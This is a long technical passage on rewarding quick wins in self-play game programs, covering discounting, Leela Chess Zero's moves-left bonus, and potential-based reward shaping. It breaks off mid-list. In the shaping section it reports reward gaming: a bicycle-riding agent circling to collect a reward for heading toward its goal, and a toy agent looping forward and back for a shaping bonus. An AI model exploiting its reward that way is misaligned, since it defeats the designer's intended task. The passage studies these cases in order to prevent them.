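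OpenAI Five, a program that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, earned rewards for events such as gaining gold or destroying a building. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI used a general method to keep these rewards zero-sum. It subtracted the enemies' average reward from each character's reward, so anything that helped one team counted against the other.

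Subtracting the loser's return from the winner's still makes a quick win worth more when the reward includes a quick-win bonus. The result is 2.4 after 20 plies and 2.2 after 60. But the subtraction cancels a step penalty completely, because both players lose the same amount. The winner's return becomes (1 − cT) − (−1 − cT) = 2, whatever the game's length T. Transferring c from a player to its opponent each time that player moves hardly helps, because the players take turns and the transfers almost cancel.

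OpenAI also scaled OpenAI Five's rewards by time, because characters become much more powerful as a Dota game goes on and late events would otherwise have dominated training. It multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes. The same factor applied to both teams, so the game stayed zero-sum. The scaling also made the same amount of gold worth more when it came sooner.

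Like a discount, a payment from the loser gives the losing side a reason to resist, so the average game may not get shorter.

### Two discounts in a self-play chess program

Braun (2026) used discounted results in an AlphaZero-style program, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. The program trained from random weights for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards, and the final run cost $43.20 in rental. After 3.25 million games averaging about 104 plies, it reached a rating of about 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on a scale based on the chess engine Stockfish 13.

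When many games were approaching a limit of 250 plies, Braun introduced discounting to encourage faster wins. The program's search multiplies a value by 0.99 for each ply it carries the value back. Training uses a weaker discount, multiplying by 0.998 for each ply left in the game.

The training discount works on probabilities, because the network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. For a position 100 plies before a win, the actual result gets a weight of 0.998^100, or about 0.82, and the remaining 0.18 is split equally between the three outcomes. The network therefore learns to predict about an 88% chance of winning, 6% of drawing and 6% of losing. The difference between the win and loss probabilities is 0.82, the discounted value of the win.

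The weaker factor is much safer on its own. At 0.998, a certain win in 200 plies is worth 0.67. A gamble that ends in 20 plies needs about an 85% chance of winning to match that. At 0.99, the same gamble needs only a 58% chance to match the certain win.

Using two factors creates an inconsistency. Suppose the network has learned its targets exactly and a position is a forced win in 60 plies. If the search stops after two plies and uses the network's value there, the win is worth 0.87. If it follows the same line for 20 plies first, the win is worth 0.75. A winning line can therefore get a lower value just because the search has explored it further. The factors also mix, because up to 10% of each training target comes from the search's own estimate, which already includes the 0.99 discount.

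It is unclear whether either discount helped. Braun describes an earlier design that had serious trouble turning an advantage into a win before the limit, but its main known fault was in the training data. To stop very long endings from dominating, that design left late-game positions out of the main training targets and searched them less deeply, so the program had little practice at finishing games.

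When a game reached the limit, the program used the value from a shallow search, instead of a real result, as the training target for the whole game. These poor targets made the program worse at finishing, so more games reached the limit. At the worst point, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and 36% to 38% of new training positions had targets from unfinished games.

Braun restored fully searched endgame positions to the training data and scored unfinished games by running a full search at the move limit. The program regained its ability to win won positions, but Braun had also added discounting and changed the move limits and resignation settings, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Braun leaves open whether either discount improves the final program.

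The recovery is therefore weak evidence for discounting. The gap in the training data explains the failure even if the reward is sound, because a player that has hardly practised endgames will struggle to win them however large the reward for speed. A designer whose games keep reaching the limit should first check that the learner trains on endgames.

Scoring unfinished games by search also changes the effect of the limit. If the search puts the final position at 0.9, training treats it as a 93% chance of a win. A player that reaches the limit in a winning position therefore gets nearly full credit, whereas AlphaZero's rules would count the game as a draw. The search score reflects the position more accurately, but it removes a reason to finish in time, so the incentive to win quickly depends more on a discount.

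### When the players have different discount factors

Everything so far assumes that both players use the same discount factor. A designer might instead train an impatient attacker against a patient defender, or pair two programs trained with different settings. If γ is 0.99 for one player and 0.998 for the other, a win for the first after 100 plies is worth 0.37 to it and −0.82 to the second, so the rewards no longer add up to zero.

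In a game without chance where the only reward is the final result, a difference in patience between the players doesn't change perfect play, because both still agree that a quicker win is better for the winner and worse for the loser. With chance involved, both players may prefer the same option. Suppose the impatient player can take a certain win in 200 plies or a gamble that gives it a 59% chance of winning in 20. It prefers the gamble, which is worth 0.147 to it, compared with 0.134 for the certain win. The patient player also prefers the gamble, which is worth −0.17 to it, compared with −0.67 for the certain loss.

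*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider class of games, in which one player can pay the other at any step. It proves that such a game may have no single value when the players' discount factors differ, because the outcome can depend on which player commits to a strategy first.

In their first example, the patient player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the impatient player 0.1. The impatient player can stay where it is, with no payments, or enter a second position. There the patient player can either send it back and pay it 1, or move to a third position and collect 1 from it at every step for ever. At the time of this choice, the endless income is worth 10 to the patient player but costs the impatient player only 1.11, because the impatient player gives so little weight to later payments.

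If the impatient player commits first, it stays put because the patient player would otherwise take the endless income, and both get 0. The patient player does better by committing first to send the impatient player back with probability 10/19 and take the income otherwise. The impatient player then has an expected return of 0, so it has no reason to refuse, while the patient player expects about 6.6. The patient player could not gain this way if both had the same discount factor, because whenever one player's expected return was 0, the other's would be 0 too.

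The patient player can do better still if it is allowed to offer a payment at the start. The impatient player loses 1/9 in present value by entering the second position and losing the endless income, so an immediate payment of 1/9 is enough to persuade it. The patient player keeps about 8.89.

The second example shows why good play may need memory. The patient player has a discount factor of 0.9, and the impatient player has a discount factor of 2/3. The patient player makes the key choice in a position that the game can reach by two routes. Half the time, chance leads there directly. Otherwise the impatient player decides whether to go there, and receives a reward of 1 if it does. The patient player can then take a reward of 1 per step forever or give it up.

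After the direct route, the patient player should always take the income. After the other route, it should take the income only three times in four, because the impatient player would otherwise avoid that route. This plan is worth 6.33 to the patient player, compared with at most about 5.32 if it had to use the same probabilities after both routes. The best plan therefore depends on how the game reached the position and includes a random choice.

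With a shared discount factor, by contrast, each player has a best strategy that depends only on the current position. A network that receives only the current position can represent such a strategy, but not the best plan in the second example. Bahmani and colleagues show that finding the best agreement is much harder in general if the players must ignore the past. The problem becomes NP-complete for strategies without random choices, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

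Letting the players count steps makes the calculation easier if they can also agree on an initial payment. Their choices then depend on the step number for a limited period, after which they follow a fixed strategy. The first period can last longer when the two discount factors are closer together. In tests on a game with a robot in a hallway, the program did not finish within ten minutes on 8×8 and 10×10 grids when the factors were 0.55 and 0.50.

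## Preferring quick wins without a fixed speed reward

Step penalties, discounts and quick-win bonuses all require the designer to decide before training how much to penalise each extra move, and that penalty applies even in positions where hurrying does harm. A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and take speed into account when the player chooses its move. This is easiest when the player knows exactly which moves win, because it can choose the quickest of them without risking the win.

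### Endgame tables and two meanings of "quickest"

Chess programs have this knowledge near the end of a game, because researchers have solved every position with up to seven pieces and stored the answers in endgame tables. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses tables that give the distance to mate, which is the number of plies until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. A winning program that follows the table gets one ply closer to mate with every ply, so it can't shuffle its pieces forever.

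Choosing the move with the shortest distance to mate can throw away a win, because that distance ignores the fifty-move rule. Under this rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row (100 plies in total) without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose 60 such plies have already been played, and White can either mate in 45 plies without a capture or pawn move, or push a pawn on ply 21 and mate on ply 61. The table ranks the first line higher because it is shorter, but the count would reach 105 at mate, so Black can claim a draw before then. In the second line, the pawn push resets the count after 80 plies, and White wins.

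Other tables give the distance to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win. *Engine parameters*, in Leela Chess Zero's documentation, lists an option that limits the program to the winning moves with the shortest such distance. With seven pieces on the board, including the two kings, at most 35 more captures and pawn moves are possible, so a player who keeps heading for the next one must eventually finish. The game may still last much longer than necessary, because a needless sacrifice that keeps the win resets the count just as a useful pawn move does.

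Haque and colleagues compared Leela's choices with the tables in about 20.6 million four-piece positions where a wrong move could change the result. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made 714 such mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. They did not count a slower win as a mistake, and they do not say how often the fifty-move rule would affect Leela's games. In endings with a queen against a rook, the search made mistakes only where the mate was many plies away. Even a designer who cares only about winning therefore has a reason to prefer faster wins, since the program is more reliable closer to the end.

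### When the values are only estimates

Outside the tables, a program has to rely on estimates, which are rarely exactly equal, so a rule that uses speed only to break exact ties will hardly ever take speed into account. If five moves all force a win, a network might rate them at 0.993, 0.991, 0.994, 0.992 and 0.990. The rule picks the third, however long that win takes, because the estimation errors differ by a few thousandths.

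Lexicographic methods put winning first and use speed only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Because the player compares estimated results, the designer adds a tolerance, δ. The player keeps every move whose estimated result is within δ of the best, then chooses the one with the shortest predicted game. The network needs separate outputs for the result and the remaining length, but the reward can still depend only on winning.

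If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, two equally good moves can appear 2ε apart, so the tolerance δ must be at least 2ε to be sure of keeping both. Errors can also make a bad move look good, so the chosen move can be worse than the best one by up to δ + 2ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, that is 0.04, equivalent to turning two wins in every hundred games into losses.

Small sacrifices can also add up, because the player measures the tolerance afresh at each position. Even with perfect estimates, a player that gives up 0.005 on each of thirty moves goes from a certain win to a value of 0.85. A limit on the total given up over the whole game would prevent this. The player would keep a running total and, once it reached the limit, always take the move with the best estimate.

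A tolerance doesn't depend on how much time a sacrifice saves. With δ = 0.01, the player will accept a drop from 0.990 to 0.981 to save two plies, but not a drop to 0.979 to save fifty. A step cost would weigh the two savings differently.

No ordinary reward can reproduce these choices. Take three moves, again with δ = 0.01:

| Move | Estimated result | Predicted plies to the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 60 |
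| B | 0.992 | 50 |
| C | 0.984 | 40 |

The player chooses B over A, and C over B, because in each case the quicker option is close enough to the slower one. But it chooses A over C, because C is too far behind A. A reward gives each option a single number, and no set of numbers can produce this circular ranking. The designer therefore has to build the rule into how the player selects moves, rather than just change the reward.

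### Leela Chess Zero's moves-left output

Leela uses a bonus instead of a strict cut-off. Its aimless moves in won endgames had the same cause as the Hex player's. According to *The new MLH settings*, an undated post on a chess forum, these moves could often stop it from winning.

In May 2020, version 0.25 of Leela Chess Zero added a third network output, alongside the move probabilities and the expected result, which predicts how many plies remain in the game. The project's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) describes shorter wins as a potential use of this output, once the project has trained networks that include it. The prediction differs from distance to mate because the network learns it from games the program played, including any aimless moves in them.

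Leela searches much as AlphaZero does. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the score that guides each simulation as Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the positions searched after a move. In the simplest case, each estimate is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. U favours probable moves with few visits. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits. The moves-left bonus raises a move's score if the move shortens a game Leela is winning or lengthens one it is losing.

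The documentation describes the bonus through several settings. The slope converts plies into points of score, and the maximum effect, 0.03 by default, caps the result. The scaling factors then make the bonus depend on how decided the game is. With their default values, the calculation for a winning player is

bonus = (slope × plies saved, up to 0.03) × (1.65Q − 0.65Q²).

The second bracket equals 1 when Q is 1. Length counts only when Q exceeds a threshold of 0.80. If the threshold were an on-off switch, the bracket would jump from 0 to about 0.90 as Q passed 0.80. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* page describes a change to a smooth transition, along with a rise in the default threshold from 0 to 0.8. One way to make the transition smooth is to replace Q in the bracket with (Q − 0.8)/0.2, the fraction of the way from the threshold to a certain win. The bracket is then 0 at the threshold, about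 0.66 when Q is 0.9, and 1 for a certain win.

In seasons 24 to 26 of TCEC, a championship for chess programs, Leela Chess Zero played with a slope of 0.0027 and a threshold of 0.8. In a position that is almost certainly won, a move that saves ten plies gets a bonus of 0.0027 × 10 = 0.027. If Q is 0.9, the smooth version above reduces this to about 0.018. The bonus reaches its cap when a move saves about a dozen plies.

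A bonus of 0.03 can offset a loss of 1.5 percentage points of winning chance if those wins become losses, or 3 points if they become draws. If a move that prolongs a won game gets an equal penalty, two moves can differ by twice as much. Leela therefore still trades winning chances for speed, but only up to a limit and only in positions it evaluates as nearly won. A penalty of 0.0027 per ply would create the same incentive to save each ply, but it would add up to 0.54 over 200 plies and affect every balanced position along the way.

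Leela's early settings were much less cautious. In the season 18 final in 2020, the slope was 0.007, the cap was 0.2 and the threshold was 0. With these settings, saving twenty plies in a won position was worth up to 0.14, enough to offset turning seven wins in a hundred into losses.

A small bonus can decide which move Leela plays when the moves are otherwise nearly equal. Suppose two winning moves have the same Q and the same probability from the network, and the search runs 800 simulations. Without a bonus, each move gets about 400 visits. If the quicker move gets a bonus of 0.027 in the search formula, with the exploration constant at its default of 1.75, the split becomes roughly 484 to 316, and Leela plays that move.

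The effect grows if the program also uses the bonus in its training games, which the 2020 announcement listed as another potential use. If the network learns the 484–316 split as its move probabilities, the quicker move gets about 558 of the next 800 visits, with no increase in the bonus. After enough rounds of training, the network may choose quick wins even when the bonus is off, as the developers hoped. The reward for a finished game doesn't change, so the value output still learns from wins, draws and losses. But those results now come from games in which the program favoured quicker wins, and the moves-left output learns from shorter games.

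There is little evidence about how well the bonus works. In *KataGo*, a mailing-list discussion started by Smith (2021), another participant wrote that the project lacked the experiments to tell whether the moves-left output had helped. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Richardson (2021) wrote that it didn't seem to add playing strength but did tend to reduce aimless endgame play. That is plausible, but Richardson gave no figures.

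The tournament results can't settle the question either. Leela won the season 17 final with a version that predated the new output and lost the season 18 final with the bonus switched on, but its network and its opponent, Stockfish, had both changed between the two finals.

### Winning within a number of moves

The Go program in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* needed quick wins because it had to prove that its wins were forced. A proof must include an answer to every opposing reply that could matter. If the opponent has five such replies at each turn, a win that gives the opponent four turns requires 5⁴ = 625 lines of play, while one that gives six turns requires 15,625. A program that plays well but picks any winning move, however slow, can therefore be bad at proving wins.

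Its training method, Faster to Life, predicts the chance of winning within each deadline of up to 30 moves. During self-play, the program usually adjusts the deadline to keep the win rate near 50%. If White wins too often, the deadline gets tighter. The idea comes from Go programs that vary komi, the points that compensate White for moving second.

The researchers combined this with a search that identifies the part of the board a win depends on. The search can then rule out all the opponent's moves outside that zone at once. The table shows how many problems each combination solved.

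| Problems and training | Without zones | With zones |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 board, ordinary training | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 7×7 board, Faster to Life | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 19×19 board, ordinary training | 0 of 106 | 36 of 106 |
| 19×19 board, Faster to Life | 6 of 106 | 68 of 106 |

An older specialised solver solved 11 of the 106 large-board problems. The small-board comparison is the better test of Faster to Life, because the researchers trained one program with it and one without. On the large board, the network with ordinary training came from ELF OpenGo, a program that plays whole games, while the researchers trained the other on life-and-death problems, so some of the rise from 36 to 68 may come from that specialised training. Both comparisons show that preferring quick wins wasn't enough on its own, since the programs solved few problems without the zones.

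Faster to Life has no per-move penalty, but a tight deadline can still make a quick gamble worth more than a slow, safe win. The program tightens the deadline whenever White wins too easily, so this choice keeps arising.

A solver can take such gambles safely because the search accepts a win only after checking the replies, but in a match a failed gamble loses the game. A match player could use the 30-move prediction to choose moves instead, but that prediction would still come from games in which White was usually trying to win sooner.

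### Ranking a result among recent ones

In Schmidt and colleagues' method, the learner's own games determine how much an extra move changes the reward. The designer only ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: quick wins, slow wins, draws, slow losses, quick losses. After each game, the program sets each player's reward to 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of recent games with a worse outcome for that player. In their tests, the recent games were those from the last five rounds of self-play, with 25 games in each round.

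Suppose the last 100 games include 60 wins and 40 losses for the player moving first, all of different lengths. The slowest win is better than 40 of the other 99 games, so it earns 2 × 40/99 − 1, or about −0.19. The slowest loss earns only slightly less, about −0.21. The fastest win earns 1 and the fastest loss −1. Although these rewards rank the results correctly, a player with a certain but very slow win would give it up for an even chance of the fastest win or the fastest loss, which averages 0.

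To prevent this, Schmidt and colleagues offer a version that gives extra weight to winning. It treats each pair of games as a two-game match. A player who wins one game and loses the other can still win the match on game length, but gets only α points instead of a full point. The table gives the rewards for the same 100 games.

| α | Fastest win | Slowest win | Slowest loss | Fastest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
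| 1 (plain ranking) | 1.00 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

With α = 0.5, the coin toss averages −0.05 and the slow win earns 0.10, so the player chooses the slow win. With α = 0, game length no longer matters. The designer must again choose how much speed is worth, although α doesn't depend on how long the games are.

The reward for a win of a given length changes during training because the games used for comparison change. Early on, when play is poor, a win in 15 plies might be the fastest of the recent wins and earn 1. Once the players have improved, the same win might be the slowest and earn −0.19. The gain from winning a ply sooner also depends on how many of the other games are wins of similar length. If 30 of the other 99 games are wins in 12 to 14 plies, winning in 11 instead of 15 raises the reward by about 0.61.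 If only one win falls between 30 and 40 plies, winning in 30 instead of 40 raises it by only 0.02.

A network that learned to predict this reward directly would soon be out of date. Schmidt and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many plies remain if the game is won or lost. The program converts these predictions into a value using the current ranking. For instance, it might combine a 60% chance of winning in 11 more plies, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. It adds the plies already played when it looks up each outcome, so the network doesn't need the move count as an input.

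They tested the method only on the opposition game. The learner with the plain ranking started slowly, because at first it had no results to compare and played at random. It then learned quickly, even though the test scored games on a scale it had never trained on. A learner with α = 0.5 improved faster at first but took some time to get past a plateau where it let winning games time out.

The experiment shows that ranking can teach quick wins. But the opposition game involves no chance, and perfect play from any starting position produces a winner, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a learner would give up safe wins in a game as uncertain as chess.

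## Adding hints during play without changing the best strategy

A learner that is rewarded only at the end of a game has to work out which of its moves led to the reward. This is slow early in training, when the learner wins and loses mostly by luck. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress during play, such as capturing a piece. These hints are meant to speed up learning without changing which strategy is best. Whether they do depends on how the designer calculates them, and a small error can turn a hint into an unintended reward for speed.

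### The bicycle that went round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

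Klassen gives a smaller version in which a rider moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 and loses 1 for each move. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, so a move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. The rider can therefore gain 1 by moving forward and then back, and can repeat this forever without reaching the goal.

The designer can fix this by subtracting the 3 when the rider retreats. A round trip then earns a total reward of −2, as it did without the hints.

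### The theorem and its proof

Klassen's lecture takes its title from the 1999 paper in which Ng, Harada and Russell turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every position a score Φ, called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

to the reward for each move. The best policies are then exactly the same as before. Any potential will do, including a misleading one, provided that a finished game has a potential of 0.

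To see why, add up the shaping rewards in a game of three plies that passes through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learner discounts each reward by γ for every ply before it, so the total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

When the discounted hints are added up over a game of T plies, the potentials of the positions between the first and the last cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(final) − Φ(start). With a final potential of 0, only −Φ(start) remains, and no move can affect that. The hints therefore change every policy's average return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

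The same sum works from any position during a game. Shaping lowers the value of every available move by the potential of the current position, so the differences between moves stay the same. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, not just the best one. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy, and a nearly best policy in the shaped game is just as close to the best in the original.

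*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that going round in a loop can earn a little shaping reward. Suppose a chess player in a position with a potential of −0.5 moves a knight out and back while the opponent does the same. With γ = 0.99, returning to the position after four plies earns 0.5 − 0.99⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.02. But the player was already due to get back 0.5 by the end of the game, and the loop delays that by four plies, which reduces its discounted value by the same 0.02, so the player gains nothing overall.

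### A queen sacrifice

Suppose a chess learner receives hints based on material. The potential of a position is 0.1 times the learner's material lead, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for a queen. Material is level, and the learner can either sacrifice its queen to force checkmate or win a knight and draw. The table uses γ = 1 for simplicity.

| | Sacrifice the queen and win | Win a knight and draw |
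|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward when the piece leaves the board | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Shaping reward when the game ends | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Result | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

Even with the hint, the learner does best to sacrifice its queen, though this is harder to discover because the sacrifice looks bad until the game ends. In most positions the hint helps, since winning a knight usually improves the chances of winning and the learner finds this out at once.

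Taking points away for lost pieces isn't enough by itself. If the designer leaves out the shaping reward at the end of the game, taking the knight and drawing is worth 0.3 and the other line is worth 0.1, so the learner chooses the draw.

A better potential gives better hints, and Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of each position's true value. If the estimate were perfect, the shaped reward would average 0 for every best move and be negative on average for every mistake, so the learner could tell them apart without waiting for the game's result.

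Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which a program had to cross a square grid. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and a move went in a random direction one time in five. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the random moves. In a harder version, the program had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. Ng and colleagues report that such hints can greatly reduce learning time. The step penalty was part of the task in these tests, so the hints did not change the preference for short routes.

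### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how moves lead from one position to another. Apart from simple changes of scale, any other addition changes the best policy in some task, though it may be harmless in a particular one.

For example, a player has one move left and two options, one that always wins and one that always loses. A bonus of 0.1 for the losing move is not potential-based, because potential-based shaping gives the same reward to both moves when they lead from the same position to a finished game. The winning move is still better, because it earns 1 and the losing move earns −0.9. In another position, one move wins 52% of the time and the other 50%, so their average results are 0.04 and 0. The same bonus raises the second move's average to 0.1, which makes it the better choice.

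*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial task allows some additions to the reward that preserve the best policies but fall outside the usual potential-based forms.

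Forbes and colleagues' method starts with any hint and corrects it during training by comparing the learner's estimates of each move's value with and without hints. It reduces a hint that would make an inferior move look as good as the best one, and increases a hint that would make one of the best moves look worse than the others. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using hints that rewarded the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their method did better than the uncorrected hints, while earlier methods that protect the best policy did not. However, the corrections are only as good as the learner's estimates, whereas the cancellation in potential-based shaping is exact from the first game.

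### The potential of the final position

If the final position has a potential other than 0, the total keeps the term γ^T Φ(final). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can make a learner choose the worse of two exits. The first exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner chooses the first, which has the lower reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

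Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move. This doesn't work, because the learner then keeps the potential it had just before the end, like the chess player who kept 0.3 for the knight. The 2017 correction sets the potential to 0 wherever a game stops, so the last move's shaping reward subtracts what the learner had built up.

The potential must also be zero when a game stops at a move limit. Otherwise, with a potential based on material, a player that is a knight ahead keeps 0.3 by playing on until the limit. The same position can have its usual potential if the game continues.

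Even giving every finished game the same potential can change the best strategy. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. The leftover reward is then 0.41 for a game of 20 plies and 0.27 for a game of 60, whoever wins. This unintentionally rewards both players, including the loser, for finishing early. If the final potential is −0.5, the leftover is a penalty that shrinks from 0.41 after 20 plies to 0.27 after 60, which favours long games. A losing player then gains more by stalling than before, and a player heading for a draw, who would otherwise be indifferent to length, prefers a longer game. A winning player still does best to win quickly, but delay reduces its return only half as much as before. At γ = 1 the leftover is the same for every game and has no effect.

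Leaving γ out of the shaping formula also weakens the incentive to win quickly. Suppose a player is a queen ahead, with a potential of 0.9, and can win now or one ply later. With γ = 0.99, waiting lowers the return by 0.01, both without hints and with the correct formula. But if the designer uses Φ(next) − Φ(current) while the learner discounts by 0.99, winning now gives a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and winning a ply later gives 0.099, a difference of only 0.001. With a potential above 1, the player would do better by delaying the win, because ending the game would subtract more than the win adds.

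### Why a speed reward can't be potential-based

Potential-based shaping adds the same total to every game from a given starting position. A speed reward has to add different totals to a win in 20 plies and a win in 60, so it can't be potential-based, even if it only breaks ties. Under the win-only reward, a policy that is certain to win slowly is as good as one that is certain to win quickly, and potential-based shaping keeps them tied. A speed reward is meant to break that tie, so that the slow policy is no longer among the best.

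A step cost nevertheless looks very much like shaping. Let the potential after t plies be −ct, with γ = 1. Each ply then changes the potential by

−c(t + 1) − (−ct) = −c,

which is exactly the step cost. The difference lies in the last ply. In a game of 40 plies with c = 0.005, the first 39 plies cost 0.195 in total. Correct shaping resets the potential to 0 when the game ends, so the last ply earns 0.195 and cancels the earlier costs. An ordinary step cost has no such repayment and takes another 0.005 instead. It is potential-based shaping with the final repayment left out, and it encourages speed only because of that omission.

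With a discount, the potential doesn't need to depend on the clock. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. For a step cost of c, the potential is c/(1 − γ), since

γ × c/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c.

In a task that never ends, the step costs add up to −c/(1 − γ) whatever the learner does, so they have no effect on the best policy. In a game that ends after T plies, the total is

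−c/(1 − γ) + γ^T × c/(1 − γ).

The second term is a reward of c/(1 − γ) for ending the game, discounted like any other. Müller and Kudenko warn that shifting every reward by the same constant can therefore change the best policy. Earlier work on such shifts had missed this.

The prize also explains why a losing player hurries only if c is above 1 − γ. When c equals 1 − γ, the prize is 1, which cancels the −1 for the loss.

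Restoring the repayment would remove the effect on speed, but it could make learning harder. With c = 0.005 and γ = 0.999, the constant potential is 5, so the last ply would carry a shaping reward of −5, making its total reward −4 for a win and −6 for a loss. The best policy would be the same, but a learner early in training might come to avoid ending games. Müller and Kudenko describe this risk and the opposite one, where a large positive shaping reward on the last move attracts the learner to any ending it has found.

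A designer who wants faster wins therefore has to build the incentive for speed into the game's own reward. The designer can then add potential-based hints without strengthening or weakening that incentive.

### Hints as a head start

Many learners keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the expected return after each possible move in each position. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the learner's starting Q-values.

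Suppose position A has a potential of 0.2 and position B has 0.6. A move from A to B earns no reward, γ is 1, and two learners each correct half of each error. The first learner uses shaping and starts with estimates of 0. The move brings a shaping reward of 0.4, so its Q-value rises by 0.2. The second learner has no shaping but starts with estimates of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. The move is 0.4 better than expected, so its Q-value rises by 0.2 too. The two learners always make the same corrections, so their estimates in any position differ only by its potential. They therefore choose the same moves if they compare moves by the differences between Q-values, as nearly all learners do.

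The proof covers learners that store a separate value for every position and move. A neural network shares its weights between positions, so the designer can't easily set each starting value separately. For a small game, though, the designer can choose good starting values and leave the reward unchanged.

The result also shows that an unhelpful potential can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time. High starting estimates avoid this in tasks without randomness, because the learner lowers its estimate for each move that falls short, which makes it more likely to choose moves it hasn't tried.

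Müller and Kudenko found that the usefulness of even perfect hints depends on the learner's starting Q-values. They trained a learner to cross a 25×25 grid, using each position's true value as its potential. With starting Q-values of 0, it quickly found a good route. With starting values of 1 or −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. At 1, it had to try every move before it could recognise the good ones, and at −1 it could get stuck on poor moves it tried early.

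### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the hints as training goes on or phase them out. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe if the program uses each position's potential at the time the learner visits it:

γΦ(next, at arrival) − Φ(current, at its own arrival).

The learner adds a position's potential when it enters that position and subtracts the same number when it leaves, so the terms still cancel even if the potential never stops changing.

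To demonstrate this, Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials. A learner had to find its way through a maze, losing 1 point per step and gaining 100 for reaching the goal. Each time it entered a square, the program gave that square a random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, so they encouraged the learner to move away from it. Over 1,000 attempts, both learners still found the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than a learner without hints.

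They also tested a game for two cooperating players. The first player chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky one, where the players get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Without hints, the players learned the best plan less than 10% of the time. With hints based on random potentials, they learned it more often and never settled on the −10 outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. The hints changed which equilibrium the players reached but did not create a new one. Grześ shows that a large final potential can create one. If a version of this game ends at the −10 outcome and that outcome has a high enough potential, both players will aim for it.

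Choosing between equilibria matters less in an ordinary board game. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so hints can't lead perfect players to one that is worse for either of them.

*A Unified Framework* (2026) restates the conditions. If the task never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed limits. If it ends, the final potential must not depend on the last move and is normally 0. Each potential must also be known when the learner reaches the position. If the potential depends on something besides the position and the clock, such as the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies only to a larger problem that treats this information as part of the position.

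Many programs break the condition on timing without anyone noticing, because they store past moves and train on them again later. Suppose a position had a potential of 0.2 when the learner passed through it and has since been updated to 0.5. If the program credits the move into the position with 0.5 but still subtracts only 0.2 for the move out, a reward of 0.3 never cancels. Recalculating both moves with the current potential makes the rewards cancel again, but the shaped game then changes slightly with every update. The theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns under those changes.

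Forbes and colleagues also describe a 2015 method meant to add any hint without changing the best policy. It converted the hint into a changing potential that also depended on the learner's move. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion could change the best policy.

### Shaping in AlphaZero

Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, tested hints in Othello, a game in which players turn over each other's discs. Their potential was a weighted sum of seven features that human players value:

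- the difference in discs
- the number of legal moves
- the number of empty squares next to enemy discs
- corners held
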